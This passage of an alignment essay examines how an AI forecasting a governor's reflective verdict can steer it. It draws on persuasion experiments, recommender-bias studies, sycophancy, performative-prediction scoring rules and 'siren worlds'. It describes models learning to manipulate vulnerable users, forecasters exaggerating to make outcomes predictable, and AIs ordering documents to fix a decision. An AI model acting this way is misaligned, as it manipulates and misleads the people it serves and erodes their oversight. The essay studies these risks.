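Results on voting are less consistent. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues dividing the two coalitions during a Swedish general election. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and the false feedback shifted some voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, carried out in Argentina, found no such shift. People there were less confident in altered answers even when they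 hadn't noticed the alteration, as if some trace of the original view remained. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

### How much of a preference is there beforehand?

*Constructive Alignment* reviews a long tradition in psychology and economics which holds that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. People view a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told the corresponding death rate. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Choosing an option can itself lead people to value it more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

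If a question helps to create its answer, an AI can't solve the problem by asking the governor more questions. It has to decide whether to ask for a choice, a rating or a price, and each kind of question might change the governor in a different way.

However, in Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, people restated their unaltered opinions within about a point of the original on average, and waiting a week made little difference. In both Swedish studies of moral and political answers, people were also more likely to correct a false answer when they held their real one strongly. These results suggest that people have firm values on some questions and loose ones on others, rather than no stored values at all. Milli and colleagues' robot, which infers a fixed list of preferences, might do quite well on the firm ones. The governor's values about the valley probably aren't firm, because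 a conscientious governor who has never faced such a decision has good reason to be unsure.

### Predicted ratings that pull real ones

The closest laboratory case of a self-fulfilling forecast of preference comes from systems that recommend films and television. Such a system predicts how much you will like something, shows you the prediction, and later asks for your rating. If the prediction affects the rating, the rating is not a fully independent test of the prediction.

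*Is seeing believing?* (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. When they saw no prediction, they mostly gave the same rating. When they saw a supposed prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move in that direction. But they were rating the films from memory, so they could have used the prediction to make up for what they had forgotten.

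Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, collected ratings immediately after people watched something. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched a television episode they had not seen before. Some were told that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and others were told 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The second experiment took predictions from a working recommender and shifted them up or down. The third used jokes, so that each person saw predictions distorted by several different amounts.

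Ratings moved towards the false predictions in proportion to the size of the distortion. Some people had heard that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. How far ratings moved also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which shouldn't have mattered if they were just repeating the number on the screen.

A small model shows what this does to the system's record. Suppose a viewer would have given a rating of r without any prompting, and the system shows a prediction p. If the prediction pulls the rating by a fraction k of the distance between them, the viewer reports

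m = r + k(p − r),

and the system's measured error is

p − m = (1 − k)(p − r).

If, for example, k = 0.3 and a viewer's unprompted rating would be 3, a prediction of 4.5 produces a reported rating of 3.45, and a prediction of 1.5 produces 2.55. Both predictions are 1.5 points away from the unprompted rating, but their measured error is only 1.05 points, or 30% less, because the viewer saw them.

The distortion can also spread, because the system learns from the ratings it has influenced. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested different ways of displaying predictions, and none removed the bias completely.

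We can't tell from these experiments whether people enjoyed the episode more or just reported a higher number. The stakes were also very low, since people were only rating a sitcom. But the effect of perceived reliability is worrying for the governor's case, because the predictor is assumed to have an excellent record. An uncertain governor could reasonably give its forecast a lot of weight, and the more weight the governor gives it, the weaker the governor's agreement is as evidence that the forecast was right.

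### Conversations with AI

Besides displaying a number, a conversational AI can argue, answer objections and choose which facts to bring up next. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed the opinion with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

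The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. When the researchers contacted people again a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied information. The researchers randomly assigned them one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The experiments don't establish that falsehood explained the persuasion, because a model that makes more claims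 in a short conversation may simply make more mistakes. They therefore don't show that an honest AI would be less of a threat to the governor's judgement.

Personalization added surprisingly little to persuasion, only 0.4 points across all the methods. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. This result counts against the idea that AI already persuades mainly by finding each person's weak spots. It is weaker evidence about a predictor that has worked with the governor for years, because a short questionnaire captures much less than such a predictor would know.

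One part of the study comes close to the predictor's double role, because it used forecasts to steer the listener. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict, at each turn, how much a possible reply would change the listener's belief. The system then generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models, and made a small one roughly as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

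These results are a lower bound on what later systems might do, since the newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders and finds the AI more persuasive.

In all these experiments somebody told the AI to persuade, but an AI can also learn to persuade when its training rewards influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models learned to get it through manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can reward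 manipulation but doesn't estimate how often it would work on real people.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Flattering someone differs from changing their considered verdict, but if an AI is trained on its governor's approval, replies that make the governor easier to please will tend to score well, even if nobody wanted them.

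### Forecasting a particular person

Researchers have tested forecasts of individuals by building "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a specific person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a model. They compared the model's answers on a large social survey with each person's own.

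People don't always give the same answer twice, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard. Park and colleagues had participants retake the survey two weeks later and used their consistency as the yardstick:

normalized accuracy = (how often the twin matches the person) ÷ (how often the person matches themselves).

If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and their twin matches 68, the twin scores 68/80, or 0.85, which was about the average in the study.

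Twins can get high scores by predicting what most people think, so these scores don't show how well twins capture the differences between people. If 70% of a population supports a policy, a twin that always answers "support" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twins capture those differences. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.2 on average. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' did.

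So models of that generation could reproduce many survey answers but were poor at telling one person from another, at least on new questions. Later models may be better at this, but no model can always predict a person's answer if it changes from one fortnight to the next for no discernible reason.

Steering a verdict, however, may need much less knowledge than forecasting an undisturbed one. The wording experiment with philosophers shows this, because its results closely resemble the invented numbers in the valley case.

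| What the philosopher read | Chose the gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would die | 79% | 21% |
| How many people would be saved | 32% | 68% |

Suppose a predictor has to forecast what one of these philosophers will choose, and knows only the published averages. If a coin toss decides the wording and the predictor doesn't see the result, its best forecast is "gamble", which is right about 56% of the time. If the predictor chooses the wording, it can forecast "gamble", describe the options in terms of deaths, and be right 79% of the time. Or it can forecast "certain option", describe them in terms of lives saved, and be right 68% of the time. Either way, its accuracy rises without it learning anything about the philosopher.

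A predictor that can see the wording but not influence it also does well, with about 74% of its forecasts correct, so an auditor couldn't tell from a high score whether any steering had taken place.

This makes the weak results for digital twins less reassuring, because an AI could be bad at predicting what the governor would have decided alone and still be good at predicting what the governor will decide after reading a file the AI prepared.

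### Minutes are not months

None of these experiments studied anything like a reflective verdict. The philosophers told to reflect spent a minute or two on each dilemma. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants talked for nine minutes. Researchers who followed people for a week or a month measured how much of an earlier influence remained, and did not ask anyone to spend that time gathering evidence and reconsidering.

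Longer reflection could weaken these effects. The false political answers lost more than half their influence in a week, and the order of the trolley cases had no detectable effect on philosophers' final view of the Double Effect. But longer reflection could also strengthen the effects, since people who explained a false answer moved further towards it than people who only read it back.

The experiments also didn't test the kind of predictor the argument assumes. The researchers compared a few orders, wordings or strategies, mostly chosen in advance and applied to everyone. Even the system that picked among a dozen replies looked only one turn ahead. A far more capable AI could search thousands of complete paths for one commander. The measured effects can't simply be scaled up to that case, because nobody knows how many of those paths would lead to different verdicts.

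A more direct test would give people an unfamiliar decision with real consequences and randomize the order in which they see the evidence. Everyone would eventually receive all of it, with several weeks to reread it, talk to others and change their minds. If the groups still differed at the end, that would be path-dependence in the strict sense. The researchers could then assign a forecasting system a target verdict at random, let it choose the order for some participants, and measure how often those participants reached the target verdict.

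## Forecasts that make themselves true

In the model of the recommender experiments, a displayed prediction pulls the viewer's rating partway towards itself. The only prediction that then turns out exactly right is r, the rating the viewer would have given unprompted. If all forecasts worked like this, a perfectly accurate AI would have to report what people thought before it spoke. But people can respond to forecasts so strongly that any of several different forecasts would come true if made.

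### Merton's bank

The standard example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagines the Last National Bank, which is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails by the end of the next day. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

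Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warns of a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to what happened as proof of having been right all along. A self-defeating forecast, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy", changes people's behaviour in ways that make the forecast fail. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

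The rumour about the bank was false when it started, since the bank was solvent. A forecast that the governor will endorse relocation need not be false when made. If the governor was equally likely to go either way, there was no settled verdict for the forecast to contradict. This makes it harder to apply Merton's remedy, which is to break the circle by questioning the belief that started it. Depositors could do that by looking at the bank's books, but the governor may have no earlier verdict to go back to.

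### An accurate forecast usually exists

As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasting was generally hopeless because forecasts can defeat themselves. Two papers from 1954 answered him, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and the other, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, on markets.

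Let P be the public forecast and R(P) what happens once people have heard it. The forecast is accurate if

P = R(P).

A value of P that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still right once its own effect is taken into account. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both papers used a theorem from topology to prove that a fixed point exists whenever the quantities involved are bounded and people's response is continuous, with no sudden jumps.

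When the forecast is a single probability, the argument needs no topology. Let f(p) be the chance that the governor endorses relocation after hearing the forecast p. At p = 0, the true chance can't be lower than the forecast. At p = 1, it can't be higher. If f has no jumps, the forecast and the true chance must be equal for at least one p from 0 to 1.

The theorem guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several, and it gives no method for finding one. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

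Continuity fails, for example, if a stubborn governor endorses defences whenever the AI's forecast for relocation is 0.5 or more, and endorses relocation whenever it is lower. No single number is then accurate, but the AI could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The governor would endorse relocation half the time, which matches the average forecast. Each announcement would still be useless as a guide to what the governor will do next, since 0.49 always leads to relocation and 0.51 always leads to defences.

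Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn randomized forecasts that pass a wide range of statistical checks, however abruptly people respond. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response in advance, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses observed. One decision about one valley provides only one observation, but an AI that advises thousands of officials, or simulates one governor thousands of times, would have plenty.

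### Three accurate answers

Now suppose that the governor trusts the AI's record and responds smoothly, so that after hearing p the chance of endorsing relocation is

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

In the valley case, the chance of the governor's endorsement is 0.5 without any help, and a forecast of 0.5 leaves it there. A confident forecast pulls the governor towards it, but even a forecast of 1 raises the chance only to 0.9.

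To find the fixed points, write p as 0.5 + u, so that u is the distance from an even chance. The formula becomes

f(p) = 0.5 + 1.2u − 1.6u³,

and the forecast is accurate when this equals 0.5 + u. Either u = 0 or u² = 0.125, so the accurate forecasts are about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854.

An AI will be right whether it announces an 85% or a 15% chance of relocation. Perdomo notes that someone who sees only the results of such forecasts might think the forecaster is just very good at predicting and has no influence on the outcome.

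Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a similar example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. Oesterheld and colleagues treat reporting such a fixed point as a standard of honesty, because the forecaster still believes its forecast after making it. They add that one might want more than honesty in this sense. Ideally, a very capable forecaster would not think about how to influence the world at all, and failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. Most people would agree that 0.1 is the good one for the bank. In the valley, choosing the good fixed point means deciding between relocation and defences, which is the question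 the governor was supposed to answer.

The number of accurate forecasts depends on how much the governor defers to the AI. If a more sceptical governor moves only half as far from 0.5 in response to any forecast, 0.5 is the only fixed point. In this model, the two outer fixed points disappear once the response falls below five-sixths of its original strength. People are more likely to believe an AI with an excellent record, so it may have several accurate forecasts to choose from when an AI with a mediocre record would have only one.

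### Why good scores reward exaggeration

People who train or pay forecasters usually score them. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. Squared error is a familiar example. If y is 1 when the governor endorses relocation and 0 otherwise, the forecaster's loss is (p − y)², and lower is better. When the true chance is q, the expected loss is

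(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, and an ordinary forecaster can't change it, so the best report is p = q. This reasoning assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Most work on scoring rules makes that assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states it explicitly.

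Once the governor hears the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can reduce its loss by making the outcome less uncertain. For the deferential governor, the expected loss works out as

0.25 − 1.4u² + 3.2u⁴.

| Announced chance of relocation | True chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.125 |
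| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.097 |

The two outer fixed points score equally well, but neither is the best report. If the AI announces 0.97, it overstates the chance of relocation by about 0.07 but scores better than it could with any accurate forecast. Announcing 0.03 does equally well. The worst possible announcement is 0.5, which is the only accurate forecast that doesn't change the governor's chances.

The AI can lower its loss by exaggerating. If it raises its forecast from 0.854 to 0.864, the gap between forecast and truth adds only about 0.00002 to its loss, but the governor becomes more predictable, so the total loss falls by about 0.004. Near a fixed point, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the benefit from moving the outcome is roughly proportional to the movement. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond,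 the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts of complete certainty.

This can happen even when there is only one accurate forecast. In the sceptical governor example, an honest AI would announce 0.5, but it would score slightly better by announcing 0.75, after which the true chance would be about 0.64. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with 948 randomly generated responses. The best-scoring forecasts were an average straight-line distance of 0.1 from the true probabilities. Because the responses were artificial, the results don't show how large the errors would be with real people, but they suggest that the governor example isn't a rare exception.

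Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *performative prediction*. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which distinguishes two goals. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor would have a lower loss on the outcomes that this one produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is judged on the outcomes that it would itself produce. For the deferential governor, the three fixed points are stable, while 0.03 and 0.97 are optimal.

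Much of this research treats influence as useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a possible medical condition in time to help prevent it. Perdomo likewise criticizes merely calibrated forecasts because they can miss the better performance available from steering. That makes sense when people already agree on the outcome they want, such as less disease. But a low forecasting loss is no reason to prefer one of the governor's verdicts, because the loss rewards predictability.

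### Attempts at repair

For yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how sharply people respond to the forecast, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half.

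Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are several fixed points, the repaired rule still makes either the highest or the lowest the best report. The exponential rule in their proof gives the best score to the fixed point with the highest probability of whatever is labelled outcome 1. If the designers label relocation as outcome 1, the AI scores best at the fixed point near 0.854, and if they label defences as outcome 1, it scores best at the one near 0.146. A choice of labels that nobody would think of as political could therefore determine what happens to the villages.

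No scoring rule can do the same in general when there are three or more outcomes. The valley example would have a third outcome if the governor could also relocate only the lowest villages. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model is also limited to yes-or-no predictions and includes audits.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the AI for its effect on the outcome. The AI makes a forecast, works out what would happen if it announced it, changes the forecast to match, and repeats. At each step it treats the last outcome as given. Under suitable conditions this process settles at a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer because the AI isn't choosing among fixed points to serve any goal. But the AI's first guess still determines the verdict, however little evidence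 supports that guess. With the deferential governor, a process that starts at 0.55 ends near 0.854, and one that starts at 0.45 ends near 0.146. Such methods can also settle on bad forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where they converge to the predictor with the highest loss.

A more promising idea is to make predictors compete. Suppose the governor's staff ask an AI for the chance of relocation under each reading order before they choose one. The honest answers are 0.8 with the engineers' dossier first and 0.3 with the residents' testimony first. An honest predictor's expected squared error is 0.16 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. A single predictor therefore scores better if the staff read the dossier first, and it may distort its answers to make them choose that order.

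*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having two or more predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what another loses. With two predictors, each one's score could be the other's loss minus its own. If the other predictor is honest, the 0.16 or 0.21 appears in both losses and cancels out. The predictor is then penalized only by the square of its own error, so it can do no better than tell the truth, whichever order the staff choose. The paper proves that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and that no other kind of joint scoring can do this. A predictor still wouldn't be penalized for a false answer about the order the staff don't choose, but they can strengthen the incentive for honesty by sometimes choosing at random. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes even when the environment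 rewarded it.

This is an improvement because the staff would get honest figures for both reading orders, but they would still have to choose an order. Competition between predictors works well for someone who knows what they want and needs to know which action will achieve it. Here the predictors are forecasting the governor's view of what to want, and the figures of 0.8 and 0.3 give the staff no reason to put either document first. Competition also controls only the incentives that come from the predictors' scores. Two copies of one AI that both favoured relocation could distort their answers together without either losing to the other.

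In the 2025 paper on conditional forecasts, the forecaster makes its forecast conditional on what it announces. For the deferential governor, that could mean reporting the whole function f instead of a single number. The report can be true whatever the AI then announces, so a scoring rule can reward accuracy without penalizing the forecaster for having an effect. But someone has to pick the announcement, and if the AI picks it and still minimizes its expected loss, it will announce 0 or 1, because these make the governor most predictable and reduce that loss to 0.09. And if the staff show the governor the function itself, that is a new message, with effects that f doesn't describe.

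The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. An AI could meet that standard by announcing either 0.854 or 0.146.

### Must the governor believe the forecast?

So far the governor has been represented by a curve on a graph, but a person who hears a forecast of their own decision can also ask whether they have to accept it. Donald MacKay, a brain researcher, argued in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) that they don't. He imagines a super-scientist who can read the complete state of someone's brain and calculate what the person will decide. If the scientist keeps the prediction private, it may be correct, and onlookers would be right to believe it. But if the person reads and believes the prediction, their brain changes, and the prediction no longer describes it.

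MacKay accepts that the scientist can sometimes allow for a prediction's effect on the person who reads it. A prediction of the person's breathing rate might excite them and alter their breathing, but the scientist could calculate that effect and write down a rate that will be correct once they have read it (a fixed point). MacKay thinks this method can't work for a complete description of the part of the brain that takes in the prediction, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description is supposed to produce.

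The governor's forecast is a single number, so it is more like the breathing rate, and f has three fixed points. MacKay's argument therefore needs a further step to cover it. In *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*, Christopher Tinker explains that MacKay's test is whether a prediction has a claim to the person's "unconditional assent". MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) defines this as assent that someone is logically committed to if they accept the theory and data behind a claim. For example, anyone who accepts the laws and measurements of astronomy is committed to the predicted date of the next eclipse. But a prediction adjusted for its own effect is designed to be correct only if the person believes it, so they make no mistake if they don't believe it.

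The philosopher John Thorp objected that a computer could supply adjusted predictions that the person would be right to believe. Tinker replies that MacKay can accept this, because MacKay asked whether the person *must* believe the prediction, not whether they *could*.

Suppose the AI announces 0.854, but the governor ignores the number and goes back to the documents. The chance of relocation returns to 0.5. The forecast was wrong about this governor, but the governor made no error in ignoring it. By MacKay's argument, then, the governor should resist the temptation to sign the order now just because the AI predicts that the governor will endorse relocation. The forecast may depend on the governor accepting it, so it can't also be an independent reason to accept it.

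However, the argument concerns what the governor is obliged to believe, whereas f describes what the governor will do. An AI that knows how often governors ignore its forecasts can include that rate in f. Onlookers can then rely on the resulting forecast, because about 85% of governors who hear 0.854 will still endorse relocation, even though none of them is forced to endorse it.

Defying every forecast on principle wouldn't help the governor either. No forecast given to such a governor could be accurate, but the same is true of a switch that always outputs the opposite of its input, so this is hardly a sign of good judgement. Defiance also makes the governor easy to steer, because an AI can bring about relocation just by forecasting defences.

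### Forecasts that nobody hears

MacKay's governor knows about the forecast and so can doubt it. The depositors in Merton's bank also have to hear the rumour. But in Merton's main example, white trade unionists in the United States believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and excluded them from the unions. Shut out of most other jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to take the jobs of strikers, and the unionists took this as proof. The unionists' own actions made the belief come true, and would have done so even if the excluded workers had never heard it.

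An AI can make its forecasts come true in the same way. Suppose it never tells the governor what it expects, but puts the engineers' dossier on top if it thinks relocation is more likely than not and the residents' testimony on top otherwise. Although this seems like ordinary good service, the forecast determines which one the governor reads first, and that order influences the governor enough that forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3 for relocation would both be accurate.

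The forecast of 0.8 has the lower expected squared error of the two, because reading the dossier first makes this governor more predictable. An AI trained for accuracy would therefore learn to predict relocation.

A more scrupulous AI might try to counteract the governor's expected leaning by putting the other side's document first. Its forecasts would then defeat themselves. If it forecast 0.8, it would put the testimony on top and lower the chance to 0.3, and if it forecast 0.3, it would put the dossier on top and raise the chance to 0.8. Its best forecast would be about 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. Training for accuracy would therefore favor an AI that arranges the file to fit its forecast over one that tries to balance it.

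If the AI keeps its forecasts from the governor, hearing them can't influence the governor, but the AI can still affect the outcome by acting on them. This would be true even if the AI were scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, as long as it could still act on them. The governor also loses some protection when the AI stays silent. After hearing "85% relocation", the governor can ignore it, ask for the reasons or get a second forecast. But with only a well-organized file, the governor would first have to suspect that a forecast had shaped it, and then work out what the file would have looked like otherwise.

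## The argument that the predictor cannot help choosing the verdict

An AI that keeps its forecast to itself still has to hand the governor a file, and one of the two documents has to be on top. From this one can build an argument that no AI capable of acting on an idealized reading can avoid choosing the verdict:

1. To act on an idealized reading of an order, the AI must forecast the commander's reflective verdict.
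2. Different admissible paths of reflection lead the commander to different verdicts.
3. What the AI shows, says, does, leaves out or simulates settles which path the commander takes.
4. The AI foresees where each path leads.

Therefore, in settling the path, the AI knowingly settles the verdict it was supposed to forecast.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since an AI with no forecast would have to follow the literal order or guess. Anyone who expects all careful reflection to converge will reject the second. The third and fourth are too strong as stated, because newspapers and friends also influence the governor, and the predictor can only estimate probabilities.

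But the argument doesn't depend on certainty. Imagine a hundred governors like the one in the valley case. About 80 would endorse relocation if they read the engineers' dossier first, and about 30 would if they read the residents' testimony first. So at least 50 of them would endorse relocation after one order and defences after the other, which means that whoever arranges the file decides whether the villages stay.

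### When endorsement is the goal

Suppose the designers tell the AI to maximize the chance that the governor will endorse what it does, which looks like a natural way to implement an idealized reading. The AI controls both the path p and the act a, so it looks for the pair with the highest value of

P(the governor endorses a | p).

Relocation with the dossier first scores 0.8, defences with the testimony first score 0.7, and either act without help scores 0.5. The AI therefore puts the dossier first and relocates the villages.

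The AI picks relocation only because the engineers' case leaves this governor more certain than the residents' case does. If the residents had hired a better writer and raised their figure to 0.85, the AI would build the defences instead, even though the river and the villages would be the same.

Yudkowsky describes the general mistake in *User maximization*. If the quantity an AI maximizes includes an interaction with the user, its designers have told it to optimize the user. His example is an AI that maximizes the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If those instructions are a variable inside the formula rather than a constant outside it, the AI gains by getting the user to give easier ones, even if nobody gave it a wish to deceive or an opinion on what the instructions are about. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that this happens by default, because an AI that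 takes instructions will forecast more success in the futures where the instructions are easy.

The governor's verdict is a variable of this kind. The designers could make it a constant by fixing the path in advance and letting the AI choose only the act. If they fix the dossier first, the AI relocates the villages, and if they fix the testimony first, it builds defences. If they decide on no help at all, the two acts tie. Fixing the path removes the AI's reason to influence the governor, but the designers have to make the choice themselves.

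*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case with numbers. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now rates seeing them at −100, but if the AI converts him, he will rate seeing more at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will accept the initial loss and convert him if it has at least three steps. An AI that counts only Bob's final view will convert him even if it has only one step, because it ignores his earlier objection. The governor is in much the same position as the final Bob, since the path the AI chose has shaped the person who judges its act.

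A more capable AI can choose among more paths. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the governor endorsing relocation rather than defences varies from path to path, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The AI picks the path and act that together have the best chance of endorsement. With two paths to choose from, it can expect the governor to endorse its act about 83% of the time. With ten paths, this rises to 95%, and with a hundred, to 99.5%. Yet relocation and defences remain equally likely to be chosen, because the AI picks whichever option happens to have the path with the highest chance of endorsement.

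### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described a malicious AI that is allowed only to design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing that world about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan goes ahead. The AI's builders have made it carry out these steps honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to present.

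Armstrong thinks this gives the AI enough freedom to design a *siren world*, because a whole future is vastly more complicated than any inspection of it. Inspectors would find a siren world irresistible, but it would hide terrible suffering at a level of detail they will never reach. If something as crude as coloured flashes could hack a human mind, the AI would fill the siren world with such hacks, but Armstrong thinks it could manage without them. The siren world might look wrong and frightening at first, but also seem to contain something worth understanding. As the inspector studied it, their doubts would turn into insights, until they felt that they finally knew what they had valued all along. To the inspector, this would feel very much like successful reflection.

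Armstrong then removes the AI from the argument. If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches all possible worlds for the one inspectors would approve of most may land on one. Christiano's proposal for indirect normativity, which relies on something like this search, inspired the idea. Siren worlds may be rare, since they need extra machinery to hide what is wrong with them. But a search for approval also favours what Armstrong calls *marketing worlds*, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world needn't hide anything dreadful, but it will still look better than a truly good world, because people in a truly good world don't spend their time showing possible inspectors how happy they are.

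A search through paths of reflection could go wrong in the same way. If the AI tries every order, summary and pause, and keeps whichever leaves the governor most convinced, it is selecting for conviction, whether or not that conviction comes from a good understanding of the valley.

Armstrong proposes searching less hard. One could accept the first world that is good enough, pick at random among the acceptable ones, or consider only a limited set. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future would give 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible worlds. He thinks a set that small is unlikely to contain a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself maximizes approval.

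Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren world. A random sample of ten million worlds will almost certainly include some acceptable ones, with only one chance in 100,000 of including a siren. A sample of ten trillion will almost certainly include sirens, and a search for the highest score will find one. But the smaller sample also misses nearly all of the very best worlds. The remedy also assumes that acceptable worlds greatly outnumber sirens, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it. If the two were equally common, no sample size would help.

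In the valley, a less ambitious AI might settle for any plan that the governor is at least 60% likely to endorse. Relocation qualifies if the AI presents the dossier first, and defences qualify if it presents the testimony first. If the AI stops at the first plan that qualifies, the fate of the villages depends on which one it examines first. A shorter search protects the governor from extreme plans that only a long search would find, but it doesn't stop the AI from determining the governor's verdict.

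### An AI with nothing to gain

None of the four premises involves a motive. Suppose the AI gains nothing from either verdict or from the governor's approval, and only has to prepare the file.

Economists and philosophers have debated a similar case for more than twenty years. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food at random, or arrange it to make customers as well off as possible, to make them obese, or to give them what they would choose on their own. The last option is closest to an idealized reading. Sunstein and Thaler think it is harder to follow than it sounds, because if the arrangement strongly affects what people pick, there may be no earlier preference for the director to respect.

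Critics accept that every arrangement has some influence on people's choices but deny that anyone has to influence them *on purpose*. Pedersen explains in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* that, in the critics' view, intentional shaping replaces the chooser's judgement with the architect's. Pedersen answers that architects will contribute to people's choices in any case, and that this is a reason to permit them to do it intentionally.

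*The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) offers the version of the debate that best fits the predictor. It distinguishes control over an arrangement from control over its effects on people. Anyone who runs a cafeteria can move the food around, but only someone who can predict the results controls the effects, and that person can't give up this control by leaving the food where it is.

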